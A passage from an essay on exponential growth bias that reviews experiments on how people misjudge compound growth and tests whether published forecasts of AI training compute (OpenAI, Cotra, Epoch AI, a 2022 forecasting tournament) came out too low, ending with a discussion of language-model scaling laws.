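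The formula also fails for shrinking quantities. An asset that loses 10% of its value each year is worth 59% of its original value after five years. With *β* = 0.5, the formula gives 77%, but Levy and Tasoff found that people tend to estimate too low, as they would if they subtracted 10% of the original value each year and got 50%.

Their alternative assumes that a person compounds only part of the growth:

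*b*(*t*) = *κ*[(1 + *θρ*)^*t* + (1 − *θ*)*ρt*]

The number *θ* (*α* in Levy and Tasoff) measures how accurately someone estimates exponential growth. Someone with *θ* = 1 estimates it correctly, and someone with *θ* = 0 expects linear growth. A quantity that doubles ten times increases 1,024-fold, but someone with *θ* = 0 expects an 11-fold increase and someone with *θ* = 0.5 expects a 63-fold increase.

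### Weaknesses of the pollution experiment

Critics have questioned the design of the 1975 experiment, and the task itself has several weaknesses. The most serious is that five numbers don't determine how a series continues. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and reaches 4,353 in 1979, a fifth of the supposedly correct answer.

Nobody would extrapolate that polynomial in their head, but participants may have had good reasons to expect slower growth. Teichman and Zamir point out that real processes seldom follow a simple function for long, and that exponential growth in a closed system eventually stops. It is hard to believe that air pollution would rise another 148-fold in five years. A low forecast could therefore reflect sensible beliefs about pollution rather than a misunderstanding of exponential growth.

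Later experiments avoid this problem by stating how fast the quantity grows. Schonger and Sele told students that the number of people with a disease was growing by 26% a day and asked for the number after 30 days. The question gave them enough information to calculate the answer, but 90% answered too low. Doubt about whether a trend will continue therefore can't fully explain the bias.

The pollution task also called for an intuitive answer, so it didn't test how well people estimate when they have tools and a reason to be accurate. Levy and Tasoff paid people for accurate answers to financial questions and let them use calculators, spreadsheets or help from friends. Most still underestimated compound growth, so a lack of tools and incentives doesn't fully explain the bias either.

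A more lasting problem is how the error is measured, because a small mistake about the growth factor becomes a large one after five years. Someone who thought pollution was growing 2.2× a year instead of 2.7× would predict about 7,600, a third of the correct answer. To predict less than a tenth of it, a person had to forecast as if pollution would grow less than 1.7× a year. That is still a serious error, since the index had grown at least 2.3× in every year shown. But saying that two thirds of the forecasts were below a tenth of the correct value makes the error sound worse than saying they were at least 2.3 years behind the trend, which is equivalent. When later researchers asked for times instead of amounts, much of the bias disappeared.

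Presenting exponential growth in a more familiar form doesn't seem to be enough to prevent underestimation. In 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers published three experiments about duckweed spreading over a pond, and the bias also appeared there, according to *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020). Inverting the numbers may work better, for example by giving land per person, which falls, instead of people per square kilometre, which rises. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* tested such inverted series and found that the best 25% of participants made correct predictions.

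### Evidence from household finance

Compound interest is the form of exponential growth that most people have some experience of. In a 2009 paper, the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman defined exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a review of the research). They looked for the bias in 1977 and 1983 data from the Survey of Consumer Finances, a survey of American households.

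Stango and Zinman measured each household's bias from its answer to one question. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary, more biased households had more short-term debt relative to their income, held a smaller share of their assets in stocks, and had lower net worth. Respondents got no reward for accuracy, and a single answer is a noisy measure of how someone understands interest.

Levy and Tasoff addressed both problems by asking a representative sample of Americans a series of questions and paying them for accuracy. They estimated each person's *θ*. About a third of the sample had a *θ* of 0, meaning they ignored compounding. The median was 0.53, and 96% of people had a *θ* below 1. Showing participants a graph of how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rate made no difference.

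People with a *θ* of 1 had 62% more savings than people with a *θ* of 0, after adjustment for income, education, age and other characteristics. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the bias caused people to save less. Someone who is curious about money may both save more and learn how interest works.

Levy and Tasoff also ran a laboratory experiment in which people had to spread their spending over an imaginary lifetime. Participants spent too much early on, and many went bankrupt. They did worse when their income arrived late, as the theory predicts, because a person who underestimates compound growth overestimates what future income is worth today. Levy and Tasoff found no sign that participants learned from their mistakes during the experiment.

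### Confidence in the wrong answer

People who know their estimates are unreliable can use a calculator or ask an expert, so the bias matters most when people don't realise they have it. Levy and Tasoff tested this by offering to sell participants the correct answers to financial questions. The participants' errors cost them $13.94 on average, but they were willing to pay only $5.76 to avoid them. Levy and Tasoff calculate that participants expected to earn 74% more than they did. Reluctance to spend money in an experiment might explain part of the gap, but Hutzler and colleagues also report that people who underestimated growth were overconfident in their judgement.

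Cordes, Foltice and Langer found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019) that people greatly overestimated the accuracy of their intuitive answers but were also willing to pay too much for a calculator. These results seem to conflict, since someone who trusts their own answer shouldn't need a calculator. The researchers attribute this to people not understanding where their errors come from. A calculator fixes arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't help someone who multiplies the interest rate by the number of years, because that method ignores compounding.

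People are much better at recognising the bias in others than in themselves. After their students had answered the question about 26% daily growth, or an equivalent one about doubling times, Schonger and Sele asked how most other participants had done. In the growth-rate group, 83% said that most answers were too low, as did 91% of the doubling-time group. They were right, but most of them had made the same mistake, so knowing that the bias exists is evidently not enough to correct for it.

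### Estimates of COVID-19 cases

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study an exponential process that people were hearing about every day. In the second half of March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to guess the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. On average, people's guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated growth over the period by 45.7%.

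The researchers interpret this as people perceiving exponential growth as linear, and the averaged guesses did form almost a straight line. But poor memory could be a simpler explanation for some of the flattening. People who only roughly remember the number of cases will give similar guesses for each day, which would flatten a linear series too. Participants also underestimated the linear part of the growth, so the 45.7% probably includes some poor memory along with exponential growth bias.

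The result shows that underestimating growth is different from underestimating the number of cases. Conservatives underestimated growth more than liberals did, even though they guessed higher numbers of cases for the first three days.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The most effective remedies change how the question is asked. In an experiment by Schonger and Sele, 227 students at Swiss universities read about an imaginary country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. One group learned the daily growth rate, and the other learned the equivalent doubling time. Both groups then estimated the number of cases after 30 days without a calculator.

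| Information given | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Growth of 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |

The fast outbreaks were nearly identical, but the median answer was 17 times higher when students knew the doubling time. Knowing the doubling time also removed the underestimation for the slow outbreak, where the median answer was slightly too high.

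These answers also show that *β* depends on the task. With *α* = 1, the median answers in the four rows correspond to a *β* of about 0.39, 0.80, 0.63 and 1.05. The same students had a lower *β* for fast growth than for slow growth, and the wording changed it by more than the growth rate did. The *β* of 0.2 from the pollution experiment is therefore a poor guide to how far off people will be on another task.

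Doubling times may help mostly because they make the arithmetic easier. Cases that double every three days double ten times in thirty days, which multiplies them by roughly a thousand. Working out 1.26³⁰ in one's head is much harder. Students who ignored compounding would have multiplied 26% by 30 and got about 8,600 cases, not far below the median answer of 15,000. When students were given the doubling time, the median answer was close to what eight doublings would give, still two short of the correct ten.

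The experiment suggests that people might judge the growth of training compute better from its doubling time than from its yearly growth rate. However, Schonger and Sele compared doubling times with percentages, not with growth factors, and "5× a year" may already be easier to work with than "400% a year".

### Asking how long instead of how much

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports the full experiment, which had 459 participants. The other two groups estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases. For the fast outbreak, the correct answer was 30 days, and so was the median answer, whether students knew the growth rate or the doubling time. Only 42% of the growth-rate group and 21% of the doubling-time group thought it would take longer.

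Students might have guessed 30 days anyway because it is a round number. But the correct answer for the slow outbreak was about 80 days, a less obvious guess. The median answer there was 90 days among students given the growth rate and 80 days among those given the doubling time. In the growth-rate group, 54% of students underestimated growth, compared with 28% in the doubling-time group.

Part of the improvement is mathematical, because errors look smaller when they are measured in days instead of cases. At 26% growth a day, a tenfold error in the number of cases is an error of only ten days. The median answer of 15,000 cases was 67-fold too low, but the outbreak would have passed that number after 12 days, so the error was equivalent to 18 days. This can't explain why fewer people underestimated the growth, however, because someone who underestimates the number of cases should also overestimate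 the time needed to reach a given number.

For training compute, the equivalent question is when the largest run will be a thousand times as large as today's, rather than how large it will be in 2030. At 5× a year, a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years.

Students had even more trouble judging the effect of a change in the growth rate. Schonger and Sele asked how many cases a country would avoid by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600 among students given growth rates and 82,000 among those given doubling times. The doubling-time group's median estimates for the two separate outbreaks differ by 241,000, so these students seem to have done worse on the combined question than their own estimates implied. Students again did better when asked for a time. The measures would delay the millionth case by about 50 days, and the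 median answers were 60 days with growth rates and 50 days with doubling times.

This result matters for training compute because growth may slow. People who underestimate how much compute grows over several years at 5× a year could also underestimate how much less there would be if growth fell to 2.5× a year.

### Instructions and step-by-step estimates

Warnings about the bias have had mixed results. In a second experiment by Lammers and colleagues, some participants first read a short text explaining that many people wrongly think cases rise at a constant pace. Their guesses about recent cases followed the true curve more closely than those of a control group, but still fell short of it. The text also gave the doubling time, three days, so it isn't clear how much the warning itself helped.

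In a third experiment, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, and estimated how many cases there would be in 15 days. One group gave only a final estimate. The other first estimated the number at four intermediate points, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher on average.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this experiment with German political science students in November 2020 and found a similar effect of 142%. They also found that many of the American participants in the original experiment had given unrealistically high estimates at the first step, and they suspect that 10% to 15% hadn't read the questions properly or had answered at random. Careless answers to a question like this raise the average, because an estimate can be much further above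 the correct answer than below it.

In the German experiment, both groups read that cases had risen from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days, but only the students given intermediate steps were also told that the easiest method was to keep doubling the number. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply exponential growth once somebody explains how, but not that their intuition improved.

Forecasts of real outbreaks are also hard to judge. The researchers took the correct number for 9 April 2020 to be 50,000 doubled five times, or 1.6 million. But growth had slowed, and the United States had recorded fewer than 500,000 confirmed cases by then. The researchers would have counted an answer of 500,000 as strongly biased, even though it was almost exactly right.

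### Mathematical training and expertise

The evidence on whether education helps is inconsistent. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between *θ* and either education or age, which suggests that neither general schooling nor life experience reduces the bias. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier findings that people with more mathematical knowledge and people with relevant experience of growth also show the bias.

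Mathematical knowledge seems to reduce the error in some tasks, such as extending scatterplots or forecasting from linear charts in *Is my visualization better than yours?*. Specific mathematical skills plausibly help more than years of schooling, since the tasks mostly test whether someone knows to compound. The Swiss experiment can't settle the question because Schonger and Sele excluded students of mathematics, physics and similar subjects.

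Experience may help more indirectly. Lammers and colleagues describe research from the early 1980s, when Israel had very high inflation, suggesting that people who had lived through it were more receptive to information that corrects the bias. Repeated exposure to AI news could conceivably have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have studied this.

There also seems to be no experiment on exponential growth bias that uses trends in AI, such as training compute or benchmark scores, or that tests professional forecasters. Participants in the existing experiments were mostly students and members of the public, and most had to answer without tools. The nearest evidence on experts is a 2009 study by Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer, which found that both laypeople and experts misjudge the effect of economic growth over time.

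The laboratory evidence probably applies more to some AI forecasters than to others, depending on how they work. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute and extends it with a computer doesn't estimate compound growth by intuition, so the bias is unlikely to affect the calculation. It could still lead the forecaster to lower the result afterward because it looks implausibly large. A forecaster might also lower the result because they have good reason to expect growth to slow. The experiments can't distinguish between these two reasons, because most of them used a fixed growth rate.

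## Have forecasts of training compute been too low?

The experiments on exponential growth bias do not show whether professional AI forecasters make the same mistake. Published forecasts of training compute test this more directly, because the dates for several of them have now passed. Some were too low, but the largest error was a forecast that was too high because it assumed far too steep a trend.

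### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, May 2018) found that the training compute of the largest systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year. AlphaGo Zero had taken 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. OpenAI put AlexNet at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, so AlphaGo Zero would have taken about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

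Grok 4 came out almost 93 months after AlphaGo Zero. Extending the trend over that time gives:

1.5 × 10²³ × 2^(92.7/3.4) ≈ 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP

A model on the trend line would have taken about 48,000 times as much compute to train as Grok 4. Training it in 90 days would have required nearly 8 billion H100s, almost 500 times as many as were operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

OpenAI didn't predict that the trend in training compute would continue. It wrote that past trends can't show how long a trend will last, and claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident that this one would stop in the short term. It thought the trend could continue for "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough. Extrapolating the trend to May 2020 gives about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 300 times as much as GPT-3 used.

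OpenAI may itself have underestimated how quickly its trend would reach a limit. It wrote that "absolute limits remain far away", because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware while the largest training runs used hardware worth single-digit millions. But if that hardware cost $5 million, compute per dollar improved 1.4× a year, and training compute kept growing 11.5× a year, the cost of the largest run would have reached $1 trillion in less than six years.

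### Why the trend was too steep

Epoch AI counts only about 15 data points, so the earliest and latest systems strongly affect the estimated doubling time. A 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero gives a doubling time of 3.3 months even if the systems in between are left out.

OpenAI also chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. It listed some important results with modest compute in an appendix but left them out of the fit, including the original transformer, which took about 20,000 times less compute than OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. The trend therefore describes how fast the compute record rose and is weak evidence about typical systems.

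The starting point was also unusually low. AlexNet's developers trained it on two GTX 580 graphics cards in less than a week. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. New methods then let researchers spread some kinds of training over many more chips. A field that starts with two graphics cards can increase its training compute very fast for a few years without spending much money, but it can't repeat this once it already uses many chips.

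Sevilla and colleagues found a similar doubling time, 3.7 months, for 31 systems over almost the same period. Training compute for the 24 systems they classed as regular-scale doubled only every 4.5 months. The seven large-scale systems appeared only from late 2015, so they made a single trend line through all 31 steeper.

The researchers preferred this explanation to a simple slowdown because training compute for regular-scale systems kept growing at a similar pace after 2017, doubling every 4.2 months. Oddly, both of these doubling times are shorter than the 5.7 months they found for regular-scale systems over the whole period. Scattered data can produce this result, which is a reason not to put much weight on a trend fitted to five years.

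### The revised figure for AlphaGo Zero

Epoch AI's revised estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute is about 230 times lower than OpenAI's. For most other systems, the two organisations' estimates are close.

| System | OpenAI, 2018 (FLOP) | Epoch AI, current (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 4.7 to 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 7.3 to 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ |
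| Xception (images) | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Neural architecture search (network design) | 1.9 to 2.7 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
| GNMT (translation) | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 1.5 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |

Epoch AI may have reused some of OpenAI's calculations, so their agreement may not be independent. Still, a 230-fold gap for one system fits the explanation that the newer figure leaves out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Epoch AI doesn't explain the revision in its changelog.

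A rough calculation for AlphaZero, a closely related system, supports this explanation. AlphaZero ran its network about 800 times to choose each move. Training once on the resulting position takes about as much compute as running the network three times, so playing would take about 270 times as much compute as training.

Leaving out the compute used to generate AlphaGo Zero's games against itself is defensible if the aim is to compare it with AlexNet, which learned from existing photographs. But a forecast of costs should include the games, because generating them cost money. The same choice arises for today's reasoning models, which also generate much of their own training material.

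The choice of doubling time greatly affects extrapolations. The table below extends each estimate to July 2025 twice, once with OpenAI's doubling time and once with the 5.7 months from the 2022 study.

| Starting estimate for AlphaGo Zero | Doubling time | Implied FLOP, July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 3.4 months | 2.4 × 10³¹ | 48,000 times too high |
| OpenAI's | 5.7 months | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 24 times too high |
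| Epoch AI's | 3.4 months | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 210 times too high |
| Epoch AI's | 5.7 months | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 10 times too low |

With the slower trend, the same forecaster would have overestimated or underestimated compute depending only on whether the games counted.

The fast growth that OpenAI reported still appears after the revision, however. In Epoch AI's current table, the record for training compute doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to GNMT in September 2016. It then rose by a factor of only 1.3 in almost three years. On these figures, the trend had stopped more than a year and a half before OpenAI published it.

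### Forecasts of a slowdown

Within two months of the publication of “AI and Compute”, Ryan Carey argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that growth of 11.5× a year couldn't last because training runs would soon become unaffordable. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the data could easily mean extremely capable systems would arrive later, not sooner as was commonly thought. If a few years of progress had needed 300,000 times more compute, for example, progress might slow once developers could no longer afford such increases.

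By early 2021 the trend seemed to have ended. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Alex Lyzhov (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. He calculated that Google's 2020 chatbot Meena took slightly less compute to train than AlphaGo Zero, for which he used the older kind of estimate.

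Lyzhov estimated that returning to the trend would take a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. That multiple looks low, since ten missed doublings would be a factor of about 1,000. He was right about the trend, but less than three years later, in December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, which took about 160 times as much compute as GPT-3.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar argument in January 2022, in a report also called *AI and Compute*. They projected costs by assuming that training compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months and that the price of compute would stay constant. They concluded that the trend could last a few more years at most and that a slowdown might already have begun. They also concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties would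 prevent developers from relying on more compute alone over the next decade.

They were right that growth of 11.5× a year was unsustainable, but the compute used in the largest run in Epoch AI's table still grew 4.2× a year from September 2021 to Grok 4. A reader who took "unsustainable" to mean that compute would soon level off would have been badly wrong. They also assumed a constant price, which made the limit look somewhat closer than it was, though with growth that fast, it shifts the date by only about a year.

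The clearest example of a trend that was too slow is the 9.9-month doubling that Sevilla and colleagues found for large-scale systems in their 2022 study. The largest system in their data was Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in October 2021. Epoch AI currently estimates its training compute at 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth at that pace would have taken the largest run to 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2025, but Grok 4 used 25 times as much, and GPT-4 had already passed 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023. Even the fastest rate in the study's 95% interval, a doubling every 7.7 months, projects only a tenth of Grok 4's compute.

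This error is almost the reverse of OpenAI's. AlphaGo Zero made growth look too fast in OpenAI's data because it came at the end, but it made growth in the large-scale trend look too slow because it came near the start.

### The compute forecast in Cotra's report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted an influential report forecasting when AI would transform the economy. Her "biological anchors" model compares the compute such a system might need, based partly on the human brain, with a forecast of the largest training run a developer could afford.

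Cotra assumed that the most expensive run in 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The run would therefore be:

10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁷ = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Grok 4, at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used only 25% more compute than Cotra had forecast. Her accuracy is impressive because the largest training run she knew of was about 3,000 times smaller than her forecast. That run, for DeepMind's StarCraft II system AlphaStar, used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. She guessed that companies had already trained unreleased models two to eight times as large.

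Each of the two inputs also seems to have been roughly right. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train. Its training used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At the same price, Grok 4 would have cost around $950 million, though xAI's newer hardware may have made it cheaper. Cotra had considered her hardware prices the estimates in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken".

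Her growth rate after 2025 looks much too low, however. She assumed that spending would double every two years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half. Together these give:

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 1.9× a year

At that rate, the largest training run would reach 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2030. If compute continued to grow 5× a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach that level in spring 2027.

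Assessments of the report therefore depend on whether they use the level in 2025 or the growth rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective, says Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were close. It attributes most of her error to algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve about 1.3× a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 3×. Cotra had said she spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

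Growth in "effective compute" is growth in training compute multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency. Crox puts it at about 12× a year, compared with 2.5× in a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that built on Cotra's. Cotra's own figures for growth after 2025 also give about 2.5× (1.9 × 1.3). The retrospective gives 3.6× for both forecasters, but it gives the same number for actual growth in physical compute, so its figure for the forecasters may be a mistake.

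If physical compute is growing 3.6× a year and efficiency 3×, Cotra's rates are too low by a factor of 1.9 for compute and 2.3 for efficiency, and both errors compound every year. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034.

The retrospective also cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for quantities such as the halving time of compute prices, instead of a range that could change over time. Such a range would have left more room for fast growth.

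### The 2022 tournament

Unlike Cotra, who built a model, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered specific questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on existential risk and related topics. Among other things, they forecast spending on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the lowest price of a given amount of computing speed on a widely used processor.

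In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute (2023) compared the superforecasters' medians with Cotra's assumptions. The superforecasters expected lower spending and higher hardware prices than Cotra did. By 2023, estimates from Epoch AI suggested that some of the superforecasters' predictions for the end of 2024 were already inaccurate.

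The cost of the most expensive training run to date can only rise, and the lowest price to date can only fall, so a forecast for 2024 that was already wrong in 2023 must have expected too little change. Hadshar found it striking that the superforecasters did worse than Cotra, even though they made their forecasts two years later and for an earlier date.

This is the best evidence here that skilled forecasters underestimated the growth of AI training, because many people answered the same clearly defined question. But exponential growth bias isn't the only possible cause. The forecasters had to work with public information, and Cotra had warned of a delay between the end of a large training run and its publication. They could update their forecasts until 31 October 2022. Less than five months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had used almost eight times as much training compute as any earlier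 model in Epoch AI's table. Lyzhov and others had also pointed out that the years before the tournament gave people reason to expect slower growth.

Low estimates of compute explain little of the superforecasters' scepticism about AI. Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses their answers as inputs, but their own median estimate was 3.75%.

### Epoch AI's projections

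Epoch AI's 2024 projection has done well so far, with Grok 4 inside the range it gave for July 2025. Epoch AI's newer forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), may turn out too high. It projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. For the start of 2027, its central figure was 30, with about 10 in the conservative scenario and about 80 in the aggressive one.

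Epoch AI's table contains only three such models, but it ends in September 2025, and models often enter the database late. The projection was based on the past number of notable models with a known compute figure (44 of 70 in 2023), so it allowed for some missing estimates, but it would be too high if developers now disclose less.

Epoch AI also lowered its projection because the first result seemed implausible. In two of its three scenarios, it judged the total power needed for all the projected training runs in 2030 to be unreasonably high, so it reduced the assumed investment. The median scenario still has training compute growing 4.6× a year, with a $200 billion cluster in 2030. The adjustment had a physical reason, but from outside it looks the same as one made because of exponential growth bias. No one can check whether it was right until 2030.

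### Which way the errors went

The errors depended largely on what had happened just before each forecast. OpenAI measured a burst of growth, and its trend was too steep. The trend for large-scale systems and the tournament forecasts followed a period in which the record seemed to have stalled, and both were too low. This looks more like relying too much on the recent past than consistently underestimating growth, although there are too few forecasts to be sure.

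| Forecast or extended trend | Date | Implied value | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend | May 2018 | 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 times too high |
| Cotra, largest run | 2020 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | slightly low |
| Cotra, growth after 2025 | 2020 | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2030 | open | far too low if growth stays near 5× a year |
| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | end of the 3.4-month doubling within a few years | 4.2× a year from 2021 to 2025 | correct, but with no figure for later growth |
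| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale trend | February 2022 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 25 times too low |
| Tournament superforecasters, training cost | October 2022 | less by the end of 2024 than Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 | median already passed in 2023 | too low |
| Epoch AI, largest run | May 2024 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | within the range |
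| Epoch AI, models above 10²⁶ FLOP | May 2025 | 10 by 2026 | 3 known by September 2025 | possibly too high |

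## What does ten times more training compute buy?

Training compute is an input, so its growth doesn't by itself show how fast AI systems become more able. If compute grows 5× a year, the effect depends on how ability is related to compute:

- If each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount of ability, ability rises in a straight line over time.
- If each tenfold increase multiplies ability by a fixed number, ability grows exponentially, though usually more slowly than compute. If that number is 2, for example, ability grows 1.6× a year.
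- If ability is a test score with a maximum of 100%, it must eventually stop rising, however much compute is added.

Researchers have found all of these patterns, depending on what they measured.

### The scaling laws

The most studied measure is a language model's prediction error, or loss. Before each token of a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With a loss of 3, that probability is typically about 5%, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

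Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss *L* falls as a power of training compute *C*:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.050)

Ten times more compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude, as long as developers chose the best model size for each compute budget and had enough data.

Kaplan and colleagues knew the law had to fail eventually, because text can't be predicted perfectly and so the loss can't reach zero. They estimated that it would break down at or before about 10⁴ petaFLOP/s-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), with a loss near 1.7, though the compute figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away. Megatron-Turing NLG reached that amount of compute in October 2021, and Grok 4 used almost 600 times as much.

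Their recipe for using more compute also turned out to be wrong. For ten times more compute, they recommended a model about five times as large, trained on about twice as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2× each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

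Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, which made shorter runs look worse than they should have. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the discrepancy to small models and to leaving some parameters out of the count. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian and colleagues, 2024) also identifies problems with how Kaplan and colleagues started and tuned their runs.

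The corrected recipe has held up fairly well. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods, but the corrected method agreed with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the recipe. Predicting the loss itself is harder. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate the further researchers extrapolate it to larger runs.

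That formula includes a floor, *E*, which is the loss that even a perfect model would have. Pearce and Song give the resulting relationship with compute as:

*L* − *E* ∝ *C*^(−0.178)

Ten times more compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. If the lowest achievable loss is 1.7 and a model has a loss of 2.2, ten times more compute would lower its loss to about 2.03, and another ten times would lower it to 1.92. The total loss falls by about 8% and then by less than 6%, although the avoidable part shrinks by a third each time.

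### Are these steeply diminishing returns?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss. Under the 2020 law, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times more compute. If training compute grew 5× a year, that increase would take 8.6 years.

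Ord points out that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew this fast. He makes a similar argument about OpenAI's chart for its reasoning model o1, where accuracy on a mathematics contest rises in a straight line only because the compute axis is logarithmic. Better algorithms don't change his conclusion, because an algorithm that needs a third as much compute lowers the whole compute curve without making it less steep.

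The figure of a million depends on counting the unavoidable part of the loss. With the Chinchilla exponent, halving just the avoidable part takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 50, times more compute. If the loss has already fallen from 6 to 3 and the floor is near 1.7, no amount of compute could halve it again, although Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that another million-fold increase would do so. Ord's general point still holds because returns diminish on either measure, but the rate differs.

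Another reply is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain on useful tasks. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged diminishing returns but suggested that a model's abilities could change greatly while its loss changed smoothly. They compared this to economic growth figures, which don't identify the technologies behind the growth.

Long tasks show how this could happen. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps finishes a 69-step task half the time. If it halves its error rate, it can finish a 138-step task half the time. But if fatal mistakes fell only as fast as the loss, by 11%, the model could manage tasks just 12% longer. Researchers have estimated that ten times more compute lets models manage tasks roughly 3 to 4 times as long, so fatal mistakes must fall much faster than the average loss. That is plausible, because much of the loss comes from choices that hardly matter,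 such as which of two synonyms an author used.

Ord accepts that the real-world effects of AI may scale much better than the technical measures. People could easily tell GPT-3 from GPT-2, and GPT-4 from GPT-3. If a better model earns enough to pay for the next one, developers can keep scaling even when the technical measures improve only slightly. The term "diminishing returns" also causes confusion. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* argues that it should mean results worse than the known power laws predict, since those laws already include diminishing returns.

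### Better algorithms multiply the compute

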